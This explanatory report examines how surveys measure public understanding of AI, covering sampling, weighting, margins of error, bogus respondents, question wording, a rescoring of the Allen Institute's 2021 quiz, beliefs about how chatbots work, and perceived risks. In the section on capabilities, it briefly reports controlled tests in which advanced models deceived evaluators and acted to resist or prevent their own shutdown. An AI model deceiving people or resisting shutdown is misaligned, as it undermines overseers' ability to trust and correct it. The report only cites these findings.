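# Public and Policymaker Understanding of AI: Survey Evidence, Lessons from COVID-19 and Public Deliberation

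## How do surveys measure what people understand about AI?

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people outside the field have heard about AI, what they know about it and what they want governments to do about it. Polling firms, universities and campaign groups survey this understanding, and politicians quote the results when they argue over regulation. A related question is how governments respond to expert warnings about a danger most people have not yet experienced, and the usual comparison is COVID-19. The subject also includes experiments in which ordinary residents receive teaching on AI policy and have time to study and discuss it together.

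AI is software that does things people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing the next film to recommend. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text; LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

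Survey writers often replace terms such as AGI with their own. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tight limits on advanced AI. It asked about "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match human specialists at many kinds of task. It defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The first definition requires autonomy, which many definitions of AGI do not. A chatbot that answered every question as well as a specialist, but only when asked, might therefore count as AGI but not as Expert-level AI. The percentage of people who "expect AGI" is hard to interpret without knowing the pollster's wording.

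### Awareness, self-rated knowledge, scored knowledge and opinion

Awareness is how much a person says they have heard or read about AI. In Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026), 90% of adults in Great Britain said they had heard of at least one of several AI tools. Some of them may have false beliefs about those tools, which the question does not measure.

Self-rated knowledge is how much a person says they know. Bryson Gillette asked people how much they knew about AI technology, with answers from "no knowledge" to "expert/professional level knowledge". Verian's question about spotting AI-generated content is also a self-rating. It measured confidence rather than ability, and 39% were very or fairly confident that they could do it.

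Scored knowledge is the number of factual questions a person answers correctly. In December 2022, Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, scored 11,004 adults on six multiple-choice questions about where AI is used in daily life. Opinions can't be scored this way because they have no correct answer. For example, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 29% of US adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be positive.

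Reports sometimes mix up awareness, self-rated knowledge and scored knowledge, even in their titles. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports scores on a test, which Pew invited readers to try in *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*. Those scores are not comparable with Verian's 90%, which is the share of people who said they had heard of ChatGPT. Self-rated and scored knowledge can also relate to people's views in opposite ways. Bryson Gillette noted that people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to hold views like those of people who did badly on its list of AI capabilities.

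### Who answers

Researchers choose a random sample by chance, and nearly everyone in the population has some known probability of selection. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, then the center's vice president of methods and innovation, described the procedure. Staff draw addresses at random from a large list of US homes and send letters to them, so nobody can volunteer.

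Even when people are invited at random, those who take part may not be representative. Verian built its panel from the Royal Mail's address file and invited 5,803 members to a poll in December 2025. About a quarter of them, 1,427 people, took part. Of these participants, 27% had not voted in the 2024 general election, compared with 46% of British adults.

Pollsters repair such gaps by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. On average each non-voter in Verian's poll had to count about 1.7 times, and each Labour voter about two-thirds of a time. This works if the non-voters who answered resemble the non-voters who did not. For a survey about AI there is some reason to doubt it. Verian ran this poll on the web only, and people who stay off the web are presumably also the people least likely to have heard of ChatGPT, so the 90% is probably a little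 high. (Pew lets its panel answer by telephone, because some groups of Americans are reluctant to take surveys online.)

An opt-in sample consists of people who signed themselves up, often through an online advertisement that offers a small reward. It costs much less, but it attracts what pollsters call bogus respondents, who rush through the survey for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with four traps, and 18% fell for at least one. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.

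Weighting cannot fix the errors caused by bogus respondents, because they misreport their age and ethnicity too. If a sample has too few young adults, weighting gives more influence to everyone who claims to be young. The resulting errors can be large. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that only 3% agreed when Pew used the same wording with a random sample a few weeks later.

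Some opt-in polls are still useful. Kennedy accepts that the two methods may give similar results when they measure the views of all adults on a broad question, such as approval of the president. The errors are concentrated among young adults and in estimates of rare beliefs and behaviours. A startling figure from an opt-in panel about what under-30s believe about AI therefore deserves more suspicion than a finding that most adults are worried.

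Chatbots can now fill in questionnaires, though so far this seems to be a problem with particular suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result.

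### Where a margin of error comes from

Suppose exactly half of all adults have heard of some AI system, and a pollster asks *n* of them at random. The sample percentage will usually miss 50% slightly by chance. The typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where *p* is the true share. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is about 0.0112, or 1.12 percentage points. In 95 of 100 such samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or 2.2 points. This is the margin Bryson Gillette reported for its 2,000 interviews. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups have much wider margins. Verian's sample included 103 people aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of nearly ±10 points for a figure around 50%.

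Weighting widens the margin of error further, because a sample that relies on a few heavily weighted people contains less information than its size suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) corrected for this in an AI survey of 652 people. Its weights multiplied the variance by 1.67, making the 652 interviews worth about 390 unweighted ones, so it reported a margin of ±4.97 points instead of the ±3.8 that the uncorrected formula gives. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its margin of ±2.2 points is what the formula gives without the correction. Weights as uneven as Annenberg's would raise it to about ±2.8.

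The larger problem is that the margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for bogus respondents, misleading questions or people who refused to take part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, concedes in *Building trust through more realistic expectations* that the reported margin is usually too small. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a "total margin of error" that would include non-response.

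In Verian's poll, roughly a quarter of the people invited answered, and 90% of those had heard of an AI tool. If we assume nothing about the other three quarters, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 22% (if none of the others had heard of one) to about 98% (if all of them had). Nobody believes either extreme, but ruling them out depends on the assumption behind the weighting, which no formula for sampling error can test.

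A margin of error is valid only if respondents were chosen at random. An organiser could question 2,000 visitors to a technology conference, find that 95% know what an LLM is, and correctly calculate a margin of ±1 point. The result would still be useless as a measure of the public, because people interested in technology are more likely to attend. Surveying 20,000 visitors would only measure this group more precisely. The same problem applies to any hand-picked group, including those in many surveys of officials.

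Opt-in panels are a disputed middle case. At AAPOR's annual conference, the pollster Langer (2026) quoted the association's own statement that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". AAPOR had already softened that position by 2015, when its code began allowing measures of precision for such samples if the pollster describes the statistical model behind them and how its assumptions were checked (AAPOR, 2016). One such measure, the "credibility interval", is written with a plus-or-minus like a margin of error, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that it depends on assumptions that may be difficult to validate. The ±3.8 that YouGov reported for its 2024 AI survey of 1,145 people from its volunteer panel is best read with that warning in mind.

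### How the question shapes the answer

Verian showed interviewees the names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok and then asked whether they had heard of any of them. This prompted question measures recognition, whereas an unprompted question requires people to answer from memory. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults what came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came up most often, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and only 4% volunteered a negative view. Yet when Verian asked British adults how concerned they were about people using AI irresponsibly, 75% were very or fairly concerned. The countries and questions differ, so the gap is only suggestive. Both results can be true, because people may worry about something when a pollster raises it and seldom think of it otherwise.

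A list of options can also prompt respondents' answers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. This does not mean that 55% expect nuclear war to end humanity, because respondents were comparing the listed causes.

Small changes in wording sometimes have little effect on survey answers. An experiment in *Additional data analysis results*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), randomly assigned 2,000 people to see a statement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement was similar across the three versions, with differences no bigger than chance would produce. The format of a question may distort answers more. Pew's methodologists warn against asking people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, because those who have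 no opinion, or are confused by the question, tend to agree.

Such an answer is a non-attitude, meaning the person had no view before being asked and made one up on the spot. Unlike a bogus respondent, this person is doing their best. Questions about AI policy probably produce many non-attitudes, since few people have had reason to decide, say, how far a government should slow the development of superintelligence. An explicit "don't know" option lets people without a view say so, and between 10% and 13% of GovAI's respondents chose it.

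Researchers can also check answers by reversing the order of the options, because people with a settled view should answer the same way in either order. On one immigration question, Mercer's opt-in respondents chose one answer 43% of the time when it came first and 34% when it came second. Removing everyone who had failed a trap question cut the gap from 9 points to 4. Some of the remaining gap may come from honest people without a view, and some from bogus respondents who passed the trap questions.

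A survey's sponsor can also affect what it measures. Before Bryson Gillette's respondents weighed the benefits and risks of Superhuman AI, they read a description of it. According to the description, many AI researchers expect the step from Expert-level to Superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks, and critics warn of "extreme risks". It also mentioned enormous benefits. The answers therefore show what people think after reading a summary from a group with a position, rather than what they thought before reading it. Even so, few respondents thought Expert-level AI would quickly lead to Superhuman AI, so the description did not entirely determine their answers.

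### The Allen Institute questionnaire

Nearly all of these difficulties affect one widely repeated result, which GeekWire reported under the headline *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI*. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, wrote a quiz of 20 statements, and the polling firm Echelon Insights gave it to 1,547 US adults online from 13 to 15 July 2021. People answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to each statement, and 16 per cent passed. Nicole DeCario and Oren Etzioni, then the institute's chief executive, published the result in *We Need AI Literacy* (2021) on its PNW.ai site. Boyle's news report, *Are you illiterate about AI?* (2021), gives the publication date as 8 December 2021, but a repost of the original text gives 9 December.

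Sources differ on the pass mark. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, puts it at 12 correct answers. DeCario and Etzioni wrote "above 60%", which would mean 13, since 12 out of 20 is exactly 60%.

The difference matters once one asks how well a person who knew nothing would do. Somebody who tosses a coin for each of 20 statements can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 263,950 contain at least 12 right answers, so the coin-tosser passes 25% of the time. With a pass mark of 13 the figure is 13%. The American public, at 16%, did clearly worse than coins or slightly better than coins, depending on how one reads a phrase. (Had the sample been random, the margin of error on that 16% would have been ±1.8 points, which is small beside the 12 points that hang on the pass mark.)

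One reason people can do worse than random guessing on this test is that they admit when they don't know an answer. A person who knows ten of the 20 answers and chooses "don't know" for the rest scores 10 and fails. Someone with the same knowledge who guesses the other ten needs only two lucky guesses to reach the pass mark of 12, and passes 99% of the time. Even for someone guessing at random, choosing "don't know" just four times lowers the chance of passing from 25% to 4%. The score therefore mixes knowledge with willingness to guess, so the 16% pass rate doesn't show that the other 84% knew no more than someone guessing at random.

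The other way to score below chance is to hold a firm belief that contradicts the answer key. The key marked all three of the following statements false. 79% of respondents thought AI could write basic software programs by itself, so at most 21% scored the point. At most 36% scored the point on the statement that AI can transcribe conversations as well as a human adult. For the statement that AI can understand cause and effect, 43% said "true" and 32% did not know, which leaves 25%. Random guessing would average 1.5 points on these three statements, but the public averaged at most 0.8.

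Some of the "true" answers may come from bogus respondents who say yes to everything. GeekWire reports that Echelon matched its sample to census targets such as age and education, but doesn't mention a random draw. In Mercer's unscreened sample, though, only 7% said yes to ten or more of 15 yes-or-no questions, which is far too few to produce 79%. Most of the people who answered "true" evidently did think AI could write simple programs.

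DeCario and Etzioni concluded that "the majority of Americans are AI illiterate". They used the result to argue that the Biden administration should develop an AI literacy standard and that schools should teach the basics of AI from about the age of eleven. The headline result depended on the statements, answer key and pass mark that the institute chose, though there is no sign that they slanted the quiz to support their conclusions.

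### Scoring the same answers in 2026

The table takes statements from the quiz whose results DeepLearning.AI's article gave, and sets the institute's key beside a fair key for late 2026.

| Statement about AI | Answers in July 2021 | Key in 2021 | Fair key in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can write basic software programs by itself | 79% true | False | True |
| Can transcribe conversations as well as a human adult | 64% true | False | True for clear recordings |
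| Can drive a car as well as a human driver | About half false | False | Depends on the place and conditions |
| Can detect emotions as well as a human adult | Split about evenly three ways | False | Disputed |
| Can understand cause and effect | 43% true, 32% don't know | False | Disputed |
| Can think for itself | Split about evenly three ways | False | No agreed test |
| Can outplay top chess experts | About half true | True | True |
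| Is used by banks to detect fraud | Large majority true | True | True |

The correct answer to the software statement has changed from "false" to "true" since the survey. In July 2021 "false" was defensible, because AI tools could complete short pieces of code but needed a programmer to direct them. In October 2026 Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. The 79% of the survey's 1,547 respondents whom the institute counted as wrong would now be right.

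Correcting that one statement raises the average score by at least 0.58 points, because 79% of people gain a point and at most 21% lose one. Correcting the transcription statement adds at least another 0.28. Together, the corrections raise the average by at least 0.86 points out of 20, with no change in what people know. Calculating how many more people would pass requires the individual answers, because it depends on how many scored just below the pass mark.

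Even in 2021, specialists disputed some of the answers in the answer key. One statement was about whether AI can analyse chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, had helped lead research on this question. The algorithm in that research equalled or beat radiologists on 11 of 14 conditions, according to Stanford Engineering's *AI rivals radiologist-level X-ray screening for certain lung diseases*. In another comparison, described in Radiology Business' *Man vs. Machine*, AI picked up 71.6% of the findings on a set of X-rays and third-year trainee radiologists picked up 72%.

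That looks like "true", but systems that do well in a laboratory often do worse outside it. The Danish radiologist Louis Plesner later made the same point in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, calling the tools' accuracy in real clinical use "unclear". Ng eventually leaned towards "don't know", which would have earned him no point whichever answer the quiz counted as correct. Whether AI "understands" cause and effect or "thinks for itself" is an even worse quiz question, because informed people disagree about what the words mean. A wrong answer may only show that the respondent uses them differently from the institute.

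A score for knowledge of AI is therefore valid only for the date of its answer key. Answers about where AI is used or how developers build it hold for years, and a statement that AI can do something generally stays true once it is true. Answers change mostly for statements about what AI cannot do, and they change in favour of people who thought it could do more. Bryson Gillette's 2025 key, for instance, already listed correct translation as something AI could do. If a pollster repeated the Allen Institute's quiz today with its original key, Americans would probably score lower than in 2021. Many have since watched a chatbot write a program, and the key would mark them wrong for saying AI can do so.

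## What does the public know about AI and what it can do?

Nearly every American adult has now heard of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 48% had heard or read a lot about it, 48% a little and 3% nothing. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 26% had heard a lot. Pew reworded the question in 2026, dropping a sentence that explained what AI was. The share who had heard a lot had already reached 47% under the old wording in June 2025, so the change can't explain the rise, but it makes it hard to tell whether awareness has stopped growing since.

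Much of this exposure is slight. Among 900 US adults who shared their browsing data for March 2025 with Pew Research Center, 93% had visited at least one page that mentioned AI, even if only in passing, and 49% had visited a page mainly about AI, including chatbots' own websites. Browsing records don't cover television or conversation, which may be why nearly 8 in 10 people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2026 that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

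Fewer people use chatbots than have heard of them. In Pew's 2026 survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. Some non-users still use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot.

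Estimates of use depend heavily on what a pollster counts as AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans online on 7 April and included recommendation systems and voice assistants, and 81% had used AI at some point. In November 2025, 38% of the 1,090 adults in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) had never used AI for personal activities. (YouGov's article carries a subheading according to which more than four in five Americans use AI every day. Its own figure for daily use is 18%.)

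People also have different things in mind when they answer survey questions about AI. In the Pew survey reported in *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), chatbots were the most common first association, but they made up only 29% of answers. Another 7% of answers named images and videos, 6% generative AI or LLMs, and 3% search engines. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars.

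### How people think a chatbot produces its answers

YouGov asked the same 1,000 people what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% knew, 48% were not sure, and 18% presumably got it wrong. YouGov told people not to look it up, but they were online and could have done so, so the true share may be lower. Among daily users of AI, 41% knew, which implies about 32% among everyone else. The sample included only about 180 daily users, so chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large.

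Knowing what an abbreviation stands for is a weak test of understanding, since many people drive safely without knowing what ABS stands for. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults better questions, about what chatbots do and how they do it. They published the full dataset, which Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The table gives the results.

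| Question | Correct answer | Main wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it a question? | Guesses the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; follows a prewritten script: 21%; a person writes each answer: 6% |
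| What does it mean that AI "hallucinates"? | It makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Searchlight's own published figures for the third question include the same 45% and 21%.

The correct answer to that question is that an LLM composes new text one word or part of a word at a time. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned those probabilities during training, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. LLMs hallucinate because a likely-sounding continuation can be false.

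People choosing at random among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, so 28%, with a margin of error of ±3.2 points, is not clearly better than guessing. But people were not guessing, because nearly half chose the database, and guesses would have been spread evenly over the options. They probably borrowed this idea of a chatbot from search engines, and it is understandable, since a chatbot with access to the web often does fetch pages before it writes. It still composes the answer itself, so the option marked correct is right, though its use of the word "guessing" may have put off some people who had roughly the right idea.

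The surveys on trust give little support to Mishra's plausible worry that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 Americans surveyed in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. If 45% of adults believe in the database and 70% expect mistakes, at least 15% must do both. In NORC's survey only 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI, and half had little or none. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how often people could trust what AI generates, 21% answered most or almost all of the time.

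Graduates' answers also count against Mishra's explanation. College graduates did better than other people on Searchlight's questions about learning and hallucination, so by that explanation they should trust AI less. But NORC found that 61% of graduates had at least some trust in AI, compared with 41% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Although the samples were different and people who trust AI may use it more, misunderstanding does not look like the main source of trust.

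The hallucination question asked people to explain a piece of jargon, and someone can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the word. Mishra therefore reads too much into the answers in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. The 70% who expect mistakes are a better measure of how many people know AI is fallible.

The everyday words people use about chatbots are a poor guide to how they believe chatbots work. In interviews in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, a study from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and fell back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". CNTI treats these words as inaccurate, but chess players have long talked about what a computer is "thinking", and most of them would not defend the word if pressed.

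### What people think AI can do

The most detailed recent quiz on capabilities is part of the survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute in the autumn of 2025. The 2,000 respondents chose when AI would have each of 16 capabilities. The options were already, within two to three years, in four to nine years, in ten or more years or never, and not sure. The firm classed the 24% who got at least 12 right as high-knowledge, the 61% who got 8 to 11 as moderate, and the 15% who got 7 or fewer as low.

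"Moderate" is a generous label for the middle group. If a point depended only on whether the respondent thought AI could already do the thing, someone who tossed a coin for all 16 items would score 8 to 11 56% of the time, 7 or less 40% of the time, and 12 or more only 4% of the time. An individual score of 9 is therefore very little evidence of knowledge. On the same assumption, the public as a whole clearly did better than chance, and the best evidence is that the high group was larger and the low group smaller than guessing would produce.

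Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly. Many also gave the expected answer that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer knew about two abilities that matter for safety. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

The answer key may have been wrong about those two abilities, since the Future of Life Institute is a campaign group and had a reason to include alarming abilities and count them as real. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) says supporters of regulation point to controlled tests in which the most advanced models deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown. The AI Policy Institute is also an advocacy group, and it was presenting one side's case on this point.

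The answer key is correct about deception on any ordinary reading, because AI can produce false text and images that fool people. On a stricter reading, though, deceiving somebody might require an intention to do so, and many people doubt that AI has intentions. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a poll of 353 US adults in September 2025, 47% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, and 37% said it does. Some people whose answers on deception were marked wrong may therefore know what chatbots do but disagree about what to call it.

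The shutdown item is less reliable because respondents could confuse an AI acting to avoid shutdown in a laboratory test with an AI that is impossible to switch off. Someone who pictured the second and answered "not yet" had a sensible view but was marked wrong. The answer key is defensible if the item is read literally, since it covers attempts as well as successes, but a low score mainly shows that most people had not heard about these tests.

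Most people chose the answer scored as correct on the emotions question, but there is no agreed test for emotion in a machine, so respondents earned the point for sharing a common opinion. The answer scored as correct on the question about running a company was reasonable in 2025 but could become outdated.

### Who knows more

Education makes the most consistent difference. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 53% of the high group had a college degree, compared with 22% of the low group. NORC found that 78% of college graduates used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of people with a high school education or less.

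Using AI seems to teach people little about it, so graduates' heavier use probably doesn't explain why they know more. Bryson Gillette's high and moderate groups used AI about as much as adults in general, although 29% of the low group had never used it. In the Searchlight survey, 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces an answer, compared with 28% of all adults. Users and non-users did about equally well on hallucination (49% and 52%). A chatbot's answer looks the same whether it came from a database or from a model predicting words, so experience alone can't correct the belief that chatbots look answers up.

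Self-ratings barely distinguish the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. In the high group, 45% claimed only a basic understanding and 35% a working knowledge, so at most 20% called themselves advanced or expert. In the low group, 28% gave an answer other than no knowledge, a basic understanding or a working knowledge. Some of these were "not sure", but it is quite possible that the people who scored worst were the most likely to call themselves advanced or expert.

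The results by age are more puzzling. Young adults do much better on vocabulary. In YouGov's survey, 60% of Gen Z respondents knew what LLM stands for, compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. Gen Z was also the generation most likely to know that AI learns from huge amounts of text, while older people more often thought that it follows rules written by programmers. Yet on Bryson Gillette's capabilities quiz, people aged 55 and over made up 47% of the high-scoring group, and 36% of the low-scoring group were under 35.

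One possible explanation is that older people are more sceptical of AI, which helps them answer correctly on items such as those about emotions. Another is that some of the young respondents were bogus, because Bryson Gillette recruited part of its sample through an online panel. Testing these explanations would require the scores for each item by age. For now, there is good evidence that young people better understand how AI works and what its parts are called, but no evidence that they better understand what it can do.

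Men and women differ mostly in their awareness of AI. In Pew's survey, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI. But men made up 52% of Bryson Gillette's high scorers, only slightly more than their share of the adult population.

### Scored knowledge outside the United States

Other countries have good data on awareness of AI but much less on knowledge of it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over at randomly selected addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, and found that 97% were aware of AI. Among those aged 16 to 19, 84% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about it, compared with 48% of those aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 and over. Three quarters of people with a degree had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 19% of those with no qualifications. These figures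 are self-reported, and the American results on age are a reason not to treat them as measures of what people actually know.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, but it focuses on how people use generative AI and what effects they expect from it, rather than what they know about it. Even research on professionals relies mostly on self-ratings. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of work on doctors' attitudes to AI, found 76 studies that assessed knowledge. Only 10 of them scored answers to factual statements, while the other 66 asked participants how much they knew.

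*Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* tested people's knowledge of AI with 31 questions. Each had four options, so guessing would earn just under 8 points on average. The study also asked people to rate their own understanding on a six-point scale. The test's developers had tried it on 1,286 German university students and found that answers were consistent across questions, with an internal reliability of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

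One of its questions is what makes AI intelligent. The options are that it can walk and talk, that it has an artificial brain, that it is at least as intelligent as humans, or that it acts rationally to achieve a goal as well as possible. The last is a textbook definition and presumably the expected answer, so people who have read the textbook have an advantage. Comparing a German score on this test with an American score on Bryson Gillette's quiz would be pointless because the two measure such different things. Nobody can rank countries by knowledge of AI until somebody gives the same test in several of them.

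### Which AI people have in mind

People may judge AI by a version that is outdated or less capable than the best. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) argues that a small group of power users sees AI building software and running long research tasks, while most Americans see "a smarter search bar". It reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. Companies tend to reserve their strongest models, or higher usage limits on them, for paying customers. According to Axios, Anthropic restricted its more powerful Mythos model to a few trusted organisations.

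This makes the idea likely but doesn't prove it. The subscriber figures are not limited to Americans, and some people who pay nothing have access to a good model at work. Pew's results fit the idea, since 86% of chatbot users search for information with them and almost nobody thinks of agents first. But Pew's published figures show which brands people use, not which version they use or whether they pay. To test the idea directly, researchers could ask people what AI can do, give half of them the best available model for a few weeks, and then ask everyone again.

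The case is stronger for people who don't use chatbots at all. In Pew's survey, 45% of them said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for not using them. That judgement does not come from regular use of a current model. Many are also unlikely to revise it soon, since 40% of non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months.

### Do people overestimate or underestimate AI?

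Whether the public seems to overestimate or underestimate AI depends on the item, and partly on who chose the items. People can only underestimate AI on tasks it can do, and only overestimate it on tasks it can't. In the Allen Institute's 2021 quiz, the statements that most people got wrong had the answer "false", so the public seemed to overestimate AI. Bryson Gillette's hardest items had the answer "already can", so the public seemed to underestimate it. Neither quiz can support a general conclusion on its own.

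The individual errors are more informative. People underestimated AI on deception and shutdown, or at least had not heard what it had done in tests. Those who believe that a chatbot follows a script, or that a person types its replies, also underestimate it, because a scripted system could not handle a question its makers had not foreseen. Those who believe that it looks up answers in a database overestimate how reliable the answers are, but underestimate the model's ability to produce something new. At most 30% of Americans overestimate AI's reliability so far as to think that mistakes are rarer than "sometimes", and the true share must be lower because that 30% includes some who don't know.

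The third of people who think programmers wrote the rules that an AI system follows underestimate how much it learns from data, so they probably overestimate how much control its makers have over what it does. If engineers had written every rule, they could find the one responsible for a bad answer and delete it. Nobody can do that with an LLM, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. This may be the error in these surveys that most affects how people think about safety.

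Many people nonetheless expect AI to advance quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey expected Expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected Superhuman AI within five. The survey's descriptions named large companies working on both, which may have led respondents to expect them sooner. Even so, many people who did not know that a model had ever resisted shutdown seem to have expected AI as capable as human experts by late 2027.

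## What risks do people see, and do specialists agree?

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data. All five used random samples, so bogus respondents, a known problem in opt-in polls, can't explain the result. The table gives the figures. Gallup's negative share comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and both Annenberg figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

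| Pollster | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Neither, or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Quinnipiac (March 2026) | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their daily lives | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Pew | Whether more AI in daily life makes them concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 39% |
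| Annenberg | AI's effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half |

The gap between negative and positive views of AI depends mostly on how easily people could avoid taking a side. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while nearly everyone in the Ipsos survey picked good or bad. The negative share was 5 points higher in the Ipsos survey than in Pew's, and the positive share was 33 points higher. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most people in the middle lean towards AI when they have to choose. Roser's ratio of more than five concerned Americans to each excited one is correct for Pew's question, but the ratio of negative to positive answers in the Ipsos survey is about four to three.

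People with strong views on AI's effect on society are mostly negative. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 17% of adults in an Ipsos survey called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Adults under 30 were the most negative, at 65%. Yet across all adults surveyed, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

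In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022, when the figure was 38%, and 2023, when it reached 52% in the first reading after ChatGPT became widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. On Gallup's question, attitudes improved for two years before the "more harm than good" share rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a single year. Whether Americans have recently become more negative about AI therefore depends on the survey question.

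### Which harms people expect

The Ipsos survey also asked respondents to rate the risk of several harms from AI. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. Smaller shares saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make decisions without it (62%), increase economic inequality (54%) or cause human extinction (33%).

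People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. In the same poll, TechSpot reported, 30% of employed people feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. That may be so, but the two answers are also consistent, since AI could eliminate one job in ten and leave the other nine workers employed.

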